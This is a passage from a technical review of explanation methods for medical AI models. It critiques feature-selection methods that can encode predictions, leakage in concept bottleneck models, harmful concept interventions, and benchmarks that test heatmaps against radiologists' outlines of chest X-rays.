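SMILE is closely related to INVASE and L2X. Yang and colleagues prove that, for one modality, its objective reduces to INVASE's when β is zero. It uses the same noisy selection step as L2X. It also trains the selectors and the classifier together and hides elements by replacing them with a fixed value.

The lemma does not apply exactly to SMILE, which has a budget of k elements and is not rewarded for using fewer. SMILE's selection could still encode the prediction, since there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 of 1,000 gene values and only five classes of breast tissue to encode. Jethani and colleagues warn that L2X, which also has a fixed budget, encodes predictions when the budget is the smallest that keeps accuracy high. Yang and colleagues set k this way, at "the smallest value before performance drops".

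The compression term could encourage encoding, even though it looks like a safeguard. If half the patients have severe COVID-19, the diagnosis carries one bit of information. A selector that keeps 30 patches of lung passes on many more bits, since no two lungs look alike. Another selector might keep patches of uniform grey background, from the left edge of the scan for severe cases and from the right edge for mild ones. Its masked image would have only two versions and carry exactly one bit. Both selectors could predict equally well, but the compression term would penalize the second one less. This effect may be weak in practice, since Yang and colleagues report β values of 0.1 or lower.

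None of the checks Yang and colleagues ran on SMILE would reveal whether its selectors encode the answer in their choice of patches. The confidence test uses SMILE's own classifier, which would have learned any such code during training. In another experiment, they replaced the learned selections with random ones, which cannot encode anything, and accuracy on the COVID-19 data fell from 92.4% to 80.3%. Accuracy could have fallen because the learned selectors find informative patches, because they encode the answer, or some of both. Yang and colleagues cite neither L2X nor the work of Jethani and colleagues.

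In their study of depression, the brain regions that SMILE selected for patients overlapped substantially with those it selected for healthy people, which is mild evidence against a crude code that uses separate regions for each group. However, a code could rely on a difference in only one or two of the 25 selected blocks of brain tissue, and maps averaged over a whole group might not show it.

### EVAL-X and REAL-X

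Jethani and colleagues detect encoding by training a new predictor separately from the selector. Their method, EVAL-X, hides each feature of each training case with a probability of one half, regardless of the case's content. The new predictor learns what any set of visible features implies about the label. Because the hiding is random, the pattern of hidden features contains no code for it to learn. The developer then measures the predictor's accuracy on the features the selector chooses for unseen cases. Retraining on the selected features, as Hooker and colleagues do, could miss the encoding, because the retrained network could also learn the selector's code.

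On the digits, L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% with its own predictor to 11.4% under EVAL-X, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. INVASE's fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

REAL-X turns the same idea into a training method. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs, and its selector learns to choose features that this predictor can use. Because the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, the selector gains nothing by encoding the label in which features it picks. On the digits, REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. On the three artificial datasets, it selected the deciding feature every time, but it also picked more irrelevant features than INVASE did.

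Jethani and colleagues then used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. They trained the methods on 5,000 and kept 300 for the final test. L2X was right 75.0% of the time with its own predictor but only 54.0% under EVAL-X, barely better than chance. INVASE scored 52.3% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X, a jointly trained counterpart of REAL-X, scored 51.7%. REAL-X did better than all three. Without knowing which method had made each selection, two radiologists ranked the four selections for each of 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart.

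| Method | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 2.85 |
| L2X | 3.57 |

REAL-X ranked first almost every time, and its selections tended to follow the margins of the heart, which radiologists use to measure the heart. The ranking measures plausibility, but here it agrees with the result of the test on a separate predictor.

EVAL-X may exaggerate the problem for very small selections. A typical training example leaves about half of a digit's 784 pixels visible, so EVAL-X is rarely trained on a single pixel. Jethani and colleagues checked its accuracy on tables of 11 features. They trained a separate network on each of the 2,048 possible subsets, which would not be feasible for an X-ray. EVAL-X gave slightly lower AUCs than the separate networks and ranked the methods in nearly the same order.

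Post-hoc methods have a milder version of the problem. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM can make a class look more likely than it is, because they explain one class at a time and give low scores to evidence against it. In its example, a model predicts a 55% chance of readmission from a patient's hospital note, but an explanation that drops "denies" from "denies chest pain" could make the chance look like 80%. A test that rewards regions for preserving confidence, such as the one Yang and colleagues used, also rewards these omissions.

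The same paper ran the type of comparison that SMILE lacks, scoring ten methods with one network trained on randomly masked data, and found no consistent advantage for the trained selector, REAL-X, over post-hoc methods. The score was the average log-likelihood of the correct label as more of the top-ranked features became visible, so values nearer zero are better. On heart tracings, REAL-X came first (−0.068), just ahead of Grad-CAM (−0.069). On photographs of the retina, REAL-X came ninth (−1.879), behind integrated gradients (−1.443), LIME (−1.594) and SHAP (−1.598). On discharge notes, LIME tied for first and REAL-X failed to train.

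### What counts as encoding

EVAL-X detects a code by its effect on accuracy, without defining what a code is. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply a definition. An explanation encodes if, among patients with the same values for the selected features, the fact that the selector chose those features changes the probability of the label:

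P(y | values, selected) ≠ P(y | values)

In the blood-test example, perhaps 30% of all patients with the woman's creatinine level have enlarged hearts, but nearly all of those for whom the selector chose creatinine do, so the selector's choice adds information beyond the creatinine level itself.

By this definition, REAL-X can encode too. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, in which the colour of one side determined whether the upper or the lower animal picture supplied the label, "dog" or "cat". When REAL-X could show only one patch, it selected the relevant animal every time and left out the colour that made it relevant, much like the missing troponin result. This was a severe test, because one patch could not give a complete explanation, but developers do impose such limits to keep explanations short.

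Puli and colleagues also prove that EVAL-X can rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one. The optimal explanation under EVAL-X never encodes, but a limit on the number of features may exclude it. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score according to how much the selection reveals about the label beyond the selected values. Estimating the penalty requires training another network, which can make its own errors.

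Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) prove in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that, to guarantee a selector leaks no information, the probability of each selection must depend only on the values of the selected features, and not on the label or on anything the selector leaves out. Their example has two yes-or-no features and a label that counts how many are "yes". A selector can show the first feature if both are "yes", the second if exactly one is, and neither if both are "no". Each display then matches one count, so the predictor is always right, even though it sees an average of 0.75 features and the displayed values alone would not determine the label.

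Their remedy, SUWR, uncovers features in stages. It chooses what to uncover next using only what it has already uncovered, and it never covers a feature again. A doctor who orders each test based on the last result works similarly. SMILE's selectors read every gene value before choosing 30, so they break the rule unless they happen to learn to ignore the values they drop.

The rule is so strict that it covers harmless behaviour. When a radiologist circles the most suspicious spot on an X-ray, the circle also implies that nothing elsewhere looked worse. That counts as leakage, but doctors would not consider the circle misleading. A selector can therefore fail the formal test and still be useful. The EVAL-X score helps show whether the selected evidence supports the diagnosis by itself.

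Other researchers blame the fixed value used to replace hidden features, since it lets the predictor detect exactly which features are hidden. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, show that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X are variants of one statistical model, and identify how hidden features are replaced as a common weakness. They recommend using several realistic samples from a generative model instead, and found that this produced more reasonable selections.

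*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) instead replaces each hidden feature with a random value drawn from that feature's distribution in the data. This lets it keep training both networks together, and it avoids a weakness of REAL-X, whose predictor must handle an enormous number of possible subsets. The method is guaranteed to prevent leakage only if the random values also fit the features that stay visible, which it doesn't ensure because it draws each value independently. The experiments found no leakage, even with highly correlated features, but none used medical images. A network might easily detect independent random pixels beside smooth lung tissue.

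### Looking up the selected genes

A radiologist could not judge genes, so Yang and colleagues searched the literature. For each disease, they took the five highest-ranked of the 30 elements in each modality, 15 markers in total, and looked for studies linking them to the disease. They discuss 11 of the 15 markers for breast cancer, but some of the links are loose. The study they cite for the gene TEX10 is about colorectal cancer, and the one for the microRNA miR-520b is about head and neck cancer.

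For Alzheimer's disease, they list five microRNAs and state that these "have all been associated with breast cancer". The sentence is probably left over from the breast cancer passage, because four of the five studies they cite for this list concern Alzheimer's disease. The fifth reviews the potential of miR-484 as a marker "in health and disease". miR-484 is so widely studied that a search for almost any illness may turn up a link to it.

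The lookup has no control group, so we can't tell whether 11 out of 15 is a good result. If 70% of all the markers in the dataset had some published link to cancer, 15 markers drawn at random would include about 10 or 11 with such a link. A better check would mix the selected markers with random ones and give the list to a searcher who did not know which were which. It would also help to search each model's markers for links to the other disease. If the Alzheimer's markers had as many links to breast cancer as the breast cancer markers do, the lookup would be weak evidence about either model.

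Even a well-controlled lookup would measure plausibility. It could give a low score to an explanation that exposed a shortcut, and it would pass a selector that encoded the prediction in its choice of well-known cancer genes.

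## Models that decide through named clinical concepts

A model that selects its evidence can show a doctor which patches of an X-ray it used, but not what it found in them. Heatmaps have the same limitation, as Rudin pointed out. For example, a heatmap on the edge of a lung nodule looks the same whether the model responded to spikes, lobes or texture (*Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*).

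A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, the concept encoder, turns the patient's data into scores for a fixed list of named findings, or concepts. The second computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to grading knee X-rays and identifying birds, and its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks.

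### Correcting a finding

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the woman with the suspected enlarged heart has heart failure. A model uses two concepts: "enlarged heart", which it reads from the X-ray, and "breathless when lying flat", which it reads from the admission note. It scores them 0.80 and 0.20 and adds up points:

−3.0 + 2.0 × 0.80 + 2.5 × 0.20 = −0.9

This total corresponds to a probability of 0.29. Her doctor notices the low second score and reads in the note that the patient sleeps on three pillows because she cannot breathe without them. The encoder missed this, so the doctor changes the score to 1. The total becomes −3.0 + 1.6 + 2.5 = 1.1, and the probability rises to 0.75. Researchers call such a change a concept intervention. A doctor who disagrees with a heatmap has no comparable way to correct the model's prediction.

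An intervention can also supply information missing from the model's input. *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) describes a model for ordinary skin photographs and dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying device. If a patient has only an ordinary photograph, a dermatologist can enter a dermoscopic finding, such as branching blood vessels, and the model recalculates the diagnosis.

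The benefit of correcting a model's concept predictions varies widely. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) trained models with concept labels for only 10% of cases, then replaced every wrong concept prediction with the true label and left the final step unchanged. Diagnostic AUC rose by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. These gains come from simulating a doctor who checks every concept and never makes a mistake.

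### Scores that carry more than the concept

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, each part learns separately from true labels, so the final step learns from the findings that experts recorded. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the final step then learns from the encoder's scores. Joint training minimises

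λ × (concept error) + (diagnosis error)

A large λ keeps the scores close to the experts' labels. When λ is 0, nothing makes the scores match the concepts they are named after, and the model is an ordinary network.

In joint training, a concept's score can carry information unrelated to the concept. For example, if all patients in a group have enlarged hearts and half have heart failure, the encoder could score "enlarged heart" at 0.71 for those with heart failure and 0.70 for those without. The final step could then compute 1,000 × (score − 0.705), which gives +5 or −5 points and probabilities of 0.993 or 0.007. Every concept prediction would still count as correct, because any score above 0.5 means "present". The doctor would see almost the same score for every patient but opposite diagnoses, and could not tell what separates them, which might be the marker from the portable X-ray machine.

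This is called leakage. The score contains information beyond the concept, so the stated reasons are incomplete. Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. If a patient has an enlarged heart but not heart failure, and the doctor confirms the enlarged heart by raising its score from 0.70 to 1, the total rises to 295 points and the model predicts heart failure with certainty. Printing the weight of 1,000 would reveal the leakage, but a neural network as the final step would give no such obvious sign.

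Parisini and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the tissue contains signs of spread, joint training may encode them in the score for grade. A pathologist who corrects the grade would then also change the model's hidden estimate of spread.

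They distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a score contains more information about the diagnosis than the true concept does. In interconcept leakage, it contains more information about the other concepts than the true concept does. They show both in an artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if either concept is present. A model trained independently, with scores rounded to yes or no, showed neither. In a jointly trained model with λ = 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the label. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of these scores was more like the label's than the concept's.

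Across models and datasets, the two leakage measures strongly predicted how performance changed when the researchers corrected concepts, and did so better than earlier measures. The causes of leakage were concept representations with too much capacity, missing concepts, a final step of the wrong form, and too little weight on the concept labels.

Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds because these settings gave the highest task accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high. Choosing λ this way favours any setting in which leakage improves the diagnosis, and the leakage cannot be detected from concept accuracy. The choice of 0.01 does not show that the bird model leaked, since the effect of λ depends on the data.

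Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different measure:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis y, c is the list of true concepts, and ĉ is the list of the model's scores. In the group with enlarged hearts, knowing the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty, because half the patients have heart failure. The scores 0.70 and 0.71 remove it, so the leakage is one bit. Developers estimate the two uncertainties by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts and scores together. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the leakage estimates mostly rose and fell as expected, though a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

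The two approaches do not always agree. In the artificial task of Parisini and colleagues, the two true concepts determine the label, so H(y | c) is zero and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues must be zero, even for the model trained with λ = 0.01. This measure detects only leakage that makes up for missing concepts. A developer who used it and found zero leakage could still have a model whose concept scores do not mean what their names suggest.

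### Brain tumours from slides and graph data

*ConceptM³oE* (2026) tests how much a narrow bottleneck reduces a multimodal medical model's performance. The model sorts brain tumours into four classes using digitised tissue slides and graph data (points joined by links). Some of its concepts describe how the tissue looks, and others are biomarkers.

The full model uses concept embeddings, a design that Parisini and colleagues explain in detail, instead of reducing each concept to a single score. For each patient and concept, the network produces two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's score. With a score of 0.80, the final step receives 80% of the first list plus 20% of the second. A doctor who changes the score to 1 selects the "present" list. But the network computes both lists anew for every patient, so they can carry much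 more information than whether the concept is present.

| What the final step receives | F1, averaged over classes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One score per biomarker | 0.415 | 0.645 |
| An embedding per biomarker | 0.749 | 0.726 |
| An embedding per tissue feature | 0.773 | 0.672 |
| Tissue features feeding into biomarkers | 0.738 | 0.700 |

The first two rows differ only in how the model represents its concepts. When it used single scores, which a pathologist could read in full, instead of embeddings, F1 fell by almost half. It fell most for non-glial tumours, from 0.810 to 0.278. The AUC fell much less, so the single scores still rank patients moderately well. Single scores may be harder to train, but Parisini and colleagues found that models with embeddings perform well mainly because of the additional information embeddings carry. If that also holds here, most of the embeddings' advantage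 comes from information that the concept names don't describe.

The model in the last row moves from tissue to biomarkers to diagnosis, which is closer to how a pathologist reasons. It was no more accurate than the single-layer versions.

Other medical models allow different exceptions to the bottleneck. *An Accurate and Interpretable Hyper Graph Neural Network for GBM Survival Prediction* (2026) predicts survival with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The model's later layers receive only eight concept values from the scan. But training supervises only seven of these concepts, and an attention layer mixes all eight, so each final value can depend on the others. The patient's 18 clinical features go through a separate encoder that bypasses the concepts. A doctor can therefore trace at most the imaging part of the prediction to named concepts.

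*ShifaMind* (2026), which assigns diagnosis codes to clinical text, trains a separate component to produce concept scores for clinicians to inspect. The diagnosis does not use these scores, so correcting one would not change the diagnosis, and they do not meet the stricter test for built-in explanations.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should not try to eliminate all leakage. A strict bottleneck works well only if the concepts are complete, meaning that the input adds no information about the diagnosis once the concepts are known. Concept lists are rarely complete, because expert labels are expensive and nobody can anticipate every concept that a future task will need. Software can generate concepts without expert labels, but the resulting models tend to be less accurate than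 ordinary networks. In tests on bird photographs, independently trained models, which limit leakage, lost more accuracy than others when the concept list was short.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and correcting its concept values still improves its predictions. To encourage this, he adds a training objective that measures the diagnosis error after someone has corrected every concept. He also argues that "leakage makes a model uninterpretable" is too vague to test without a measurable definition of interpretability, while the effect of corrections can be measured.

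He also argues that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems too strong for a model whose final step receives only yes-or-no findings and learned from true labels. Those findings completely determine the output, so they explain the prediction, though they may not explain the disease.

A second difficulty is that benign leakage can include a shortcut. Suppose a model passes the portable machine's marker along a hidden path but also uses its two concepts sensibly. It could be accurate at this hospital and improve with the doctor's corrections, so the leakage would count as benign. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a problem for neural networks in general. Either way, the marker is missing from the list of findings the doctor reads as the explanation.

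### Corrections that make the diagnosis worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, tested this defence in October 2026. They study hybrid models, in which the final step receives concept scores and a residual, a set of free numbers for whatever the concepts leave out. The harm from correcting a set of concepts S is

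η(S) = (average error after correcting S) − (average error before)

A positive value means that the corrections made predictions worse.

The residual can learn to compensate for the encoder's mistakes. In the heart failure example, the encoder tends to miss breathlessness when a note mentions pillows, so the residual might learn to add 2.0 points for such notes. Before any correction, the woman's total would then be −0.9 + 2.0 = 1.1, a probability of 0.75. When the doctor corrects the breathlessness score from 0.20 to 1, the residual does not change, and the total rises to 3.1. The model now gives a probability of 0.96 because it counts the same symptom almost twice.

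Espinosa Zarlenga gives two conditions for benign leakage. Sufficiency means that the residual captures everything the input reveals about the diagnosis beyond the concepts, and localisation means that information about each concept stays in that concept's score. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting the concepts can still increase the error by any chosen amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. They measure squared error, which can't exceed 1 when the output is a probability, so the error can grow without limit only if the output is unbounded, as survival time is. More important for diagnosis, neither condition guarantees that a correction is safe.

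They also distinguish correcting every concept from correcting only some, as a busy doctor would. Training on fully corrected cases, as Espinosa Zarlenga proposes, doesn't control how the model behaves when only some concepts are corrected. A partly corrected list can be a combination that the final step wasn't trained on, much like a partly blanked-out X-ray in an occlusion test. This can happen even with a complete list, if a doctor corrects one finding and leaves a closely related one unchanged.

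In experiments on artificial data, Verghese and colleagues gave models five known concepts and checked every possible order of correcting them. In models without special training, 84% of the orders caused harm at some point. As concepts outside these five became more important, harmful orders became more common and the error left after correcting all five grew.

They then used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, trained models on 80 lists of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average error by 0.0198. After training on fully corrected cases, correcting all 50 lowered the average error by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding a penalty whenever one more correction increased the error reduced the share of such orders to 51.4%, and the average worst harm along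 an order fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy was about 78% in all three versions.

The remaining 51.4% counts any increase in error, however small, and the increases were small. But the measure averages over all photographs, so a step that looks safe can still increase the error on some of them. The simulated users also corrected concepts perfectly and in random order, whereas doctors would choose the findings that caught their attention and would sometimes be wrong. Bird photographs can't show how often a radiologist's single correction would mislead a medical model, but the result shows why simulations that correct everything, as in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, are not enough.

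### Concepts fitted to a finished model

Concepts can also serve as a post-hoc explanation. The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. A developer collects examples with and without a concept, such as fluid around the lungs, and passes them through the trained network. A simple classifier then finds the direction in latent space that best separates the two groups. The developer checks whether moving a patient's latent code slightly in that direction raises the diagnosis score.

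For example, suppose the code has two numbers, the concept's direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient of the diagnosis score is (0.5, −0.2). Moving along the direction changes the score at a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the concept raises the score for this patient. If it raises the score for 40 of 50 patients with the diagnosis, the TCAV score is 0.80.

Finding a direction for a concept inside a trained network requires far fewer concept labels than a bottleneck and does not change the network's accuracy. But the direction depends as much on the developer's examples as on the network. If most of the example patients with fluid around the lungs also have enlarged hearts, the direction may mix the two, and a high score for fluid could come from the heart. The doctor also can't correct a concept score to change the prediction, as they could with a bottleneck.

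*Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* suggests a multimodal version that would look for the same concept separately in the image and text encodings, then test its role after fusion. This could show whether "fluid around the lungs" influences the prediction through the X-ray or only through the words in the note.

Koh and colleagues compared how well the two approaches recover concepts. They fitted probes, simple linear models that read a concept from the latent code, to ordinary networks and to the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. The probes made larger errors than the concept bottleneck models, apparently because networks not trained on the concepts stored them less clearly. A bottleneck therefore identifies findings more accurately, but this does not rule out leakage.

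### What expert labels can verify

If radiologists label the concepts in new patients, a developer can check whether the model's findings are right. This is an advantage over heatmaps, because another doctor can confirm a statement about the patient such as "enlarged heart." However, Espinosa Zarlenga cites earlier work in which heatmaps of concept encoders suggested that a model can predict a concept accurately while relying partly on other features.

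Labels also can't show how the final step uses a finding. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) tried to test both where the model locates each concept and whether its diagnosis depends on the concepts. Two radiologists agreed that the model's heatmaps for individual concepts highlighted the right regions of ultrasound images, which is evidence of plausibility. The researchers then set every concept score above a threshold to zero. At the lowest threshold, 0.1, the AUC for diagnosis fell from 86.67% to 70.21%. They conclude that the classifier relies strongly on its concepts.

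The test shows that the scores matter, but not that they measure the concepts they are named after, since any leaked information would be lost along with them. The remaining 70.21% is also puzzling. No score was above 0.1, so a doctor would read every concept as absent, yet the model still ranked patients well above chance. Small differences between low scores may be legitimate estimates of risk, or they could be leakage.

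How experts assign the labels also matters. For their bird model, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of one species the same concept labels. The medical equivalent would be to mark every patient with heart failure as breathless when lying flat because textbooks list the symptom. A model could then match the labels perfectly by predicting the diagnosis, without finding the symptom in anyone. Koh and colleagues' X-ray labels avoided this problem because patients with the same grade could have different findings.

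Labels taken from reports carry a similar risk. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that agreement with diagnostic vocabulary is not enough if that vocabulary also reveals the diagnosis. A radiologist who has already diagnosed heart failure may be more likely to write "enlarged heart" in a borderline case. The review therefore calls for independent concept annotation and tests on held-out data.

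Independent labels are expensive, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls the annotation burden a major drawback of conventional concept bottleneck models. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* reduces this burden by using known statistics on how concepts and diagnoses occur together. These statistics may reflect the patients of one group of hospitals. The paper also reports concept accuracy only as an average, which could be high even if predictions for a rare finding are unreliable.

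## Radiologists' outlines as a test of explanations

A radiologist can check a finding such as "enlarged heart" by looking at the X-ray, but researchers usually check a heatmap by its overlap score or hit rate against a radiologist's outline. In the COVID-19 study, researchers could not use these scores to distinguish the heatmap methods from one another or from a second radiologist. Much larger collections of outlined chest X-rays now exist, and researchers have tested the outlines as well as the heatmaps.

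### The CheXlocalize benchmark

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) built CheXlocalize, the best-known collection of these outlines, from CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten findings on 668 test X-rays from 500 patients, including fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung, enlarged heart, and devices such as catheters and pacemakers. A consensus of five radiologists had already determined which findings were present.

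Three other radiologists, certified in Vietnam, then followed the same instructions to outline the same findings. They also marked the single point that best represented each finding. Saporta and colleagues scored this group against the first group, which gave them a human benchmark for the heatmaps.

Saporta and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and Occlusion. Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, like Grad-CAM, build on a network's coarse internal maps. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the diagnosis score back through the network layer by layer, and Occlusion draws the results of an occlusion test as a heatmap. Grad-CAM on a convolutional network called DenseNet-121 did best overall. They scored it only on X-rays where the network had correctly detected the finding, so a missed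 diagnosis did not count against the heatmap.

In the July 2022 version of the preprint, Grad-CAM's overlap score was on average 26.6% lower than the human benchmark, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The overlap results varied widely by finding. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but 56.1% higher for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and also higher for partial lung collapse. Harvard Medical School's summary of the study, *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, states that heatmap tools "consistently underperformed", which is true of the hit rate but not of the overlap score.

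A heatmap can locate a finding poorly even when the network detects it well. The network detected catheters and other devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's overlap with them was only 0.163. Each cell in its 14 by 14 heatmap was about 143 pixels wide on an image of about 2,000 pixels, much wider than a catheter. More generally, overlap was lower for small, elongated or irregular findings.

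*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used the CheXlocalize outlines to test models that answer written questions about X-rays. Chapagai and colleagues (2026) tested their two networks on 520 CheXlocalize findings that the benchmark radiologists had also marked. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the vision transformer, a newer type of image network. The radiologists' points fell inside it 88.8% of the time.

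### Moving the box

A heatmap can score well just because a disease tends to appear in the same part of the chest. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) measured how much this contributes to the score. Qiu tested Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), mainly on ChestX-ray14, where radiologists had drawn 984 boxes around eight types of finding. CAM weights a network's internal maps by the weights of its last layer, while Grad-CAM weights them by gradients.

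The test had three steps:

1. Keep the part of the heatmap above half of its range, and draw a box around the largest connected region.
2. Make copies of this box with the same size and shape, but shift them, place them at random or put them in the centre of the image.
3. Count how often each box passes, meaning that it overlaps the radiologist's box by at least 0.1.

A heatmap counted as better on a finding only if it clearly beat the best of the moved boxes in all three training runs of the network. Averaged over the eight findings, CAM's boxes passed 48.4% of the time and the best moved boxes 37.1%, so about three quarters of CAM's score remained after Qiu discarded the heatmap's position.

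Qiu also measured the share of the model's box that lies inside the radiologist's box. The table gives the number of findings won on each measure with DenseNet-121.

| Source of the box | ChestX-ray14, overlap score | ChestX-ray14, share of box | CheXlocalize, overlap score | CheXlocalize, share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 8 |
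| Radiologists | no second reader | no second reader | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The totals differ because Qiu left out any finding for which the moved boxes already scored close to the maximum. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM averaged 59.8% on the share measure, slightly below the 60.6% average for its own moved boxes.

The radiologists' row comes from the three benchmark readers, whose boxes Qiu moved in the same way. They won on between four and seven findings, depending on the measure and on how Qiu set up the comparison, so the test is not impossibly hard. It was a little easier for them because Qiu used only findings that both groups of radiologists had marked.

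The counts probably understate what the heatmaps can do. ChestX-ray14 has only 79 to 180 boxes per finding, and choosing the best moved box after seeing the results makes the test stricter than its nominal level. Heatmaps with low scores can also contain a real signal. Grad-CAM's boxes passed for only 13% of lung nodules, but whenever only one of the heatmap's box and the moved box passed, it was the heatmap's.

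### Why a fixed box finds every enlarged heart

In ChestX-ray14, a moved box passed for every enlarged heart. The heart is always in roughly the same place, and an enlarged one takes up a lot of the image. Suppose the X-ray is 100 by 100 squares, and the radiologist's box around the woman's heart is 50 wide and 35 high, an area of 1,750 squares. A central box of 60 by 60 has an area of 3,600 and might share 1,500 squares with it. The overlap score is

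1,500 / (1,750 + 3,600 − 1,500) = 0.39

This is far above the pass mark of 0.1, and the central box would score about as well on other patients. Qiu therefore excluded cardiomegaly from the ChestX-ray14 counts, which are out of seven findings instead of eight.

High scores for hearts in other studies may have the same cause. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 96.4% for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) at the original hospital and 5.3% for pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung) in Hanoi. A fixed point at the usual center of the heart would presumably also hit most enlarged hearts.

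### How box size limits the overlap score

The same central box would fail for a small nodule. If the nodule's box is 8 by 8 squares, the two boxes can share at most 64 squares, and together they cover at least 3,600. The overlap score therefore cannot exceed 64/3,600, or about 0.018, even if the nodule lies entirely inside the central box.

A box that is ρ times as large as the radiologist's can score at most 1/ρ. The typical CAM box in ChestX-ray14 was 5.92 times as large, so it could score at most 0.17. The typical Grad-CAM box was 2.80 times as large and could score at most 0.36.

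The cut-off chosen for the heatmap affects the size of the box, and therefore the score. When Qiu raised the cut-off for CAM from 50% to 70% of the heatmap's range, without changing the network or the heatmaps, the typical box shrank to 2.09 times the size of the radiologist's. The proportion of boxes that reached an overlap of 0.1 rose from 52.7% to 58.8%, while the proportion that reached 0.5 fell from 14.1% to 7.1%.

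Measures that divide by the model's area alone have a different bias, favouring small boxes over coarse heatmaps. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a study of chest X-rays in Thailand, reports that its heatmaps located 83.4% of lung nodules, but the shared area was only 0.13 of the heatmap's area. It attributes the low figure to the heatmaps' fixed scale, which makes them cover much more than a small nodule.

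### Errors in the outlines

Radiologists' boxes and outlines contain errors too. The labels in ChestX-ray14 come from software that searched reports for disease names, and the paper that introduced the collection acknowledges that no gold-standard labels exist for it. Qiu cites a radiologist's review of about 700 images from this collection and another. The images supported a smaller share of the positive labels than the documentation reported, mostly by 10 to 30 percentage points.

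Some of this uncertainty also affects the boxes. One radiologist drew each box after seeing the disease name that the software had extracted, and someone who expects to find pneumonia may mark a doubtful shadow as pneumonia. With only one reader per box, nobody can calculate how much a second reader would have differed.

CheXlocalize has a second group of readers, and the two groups' outlines differed systematically. For a typical finding, the benchmark radiologists' outline had only 68% of the area of the reference outline. Even if the smaller outline lay entirely inside the larger one, the overlap score could not exceed 0.68. Saporta and colleagues found that the radiologists' average overlap was highest for cardiomegaly, at 0.720. They point out that radiologists use discretion in deciding where a disease ends, and that hospitals may teach this differently.

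These differences also affect the moved-box test. When Qiu treated the benchmark outlines as the prediction and the reference outlines as the target, the radiologists won on overlap score for seven of eight findings. When Qiu swapped the roles, they won for four. The swap pairs a loose prediction with a tight target, and a large box often still touches the target after being moved.

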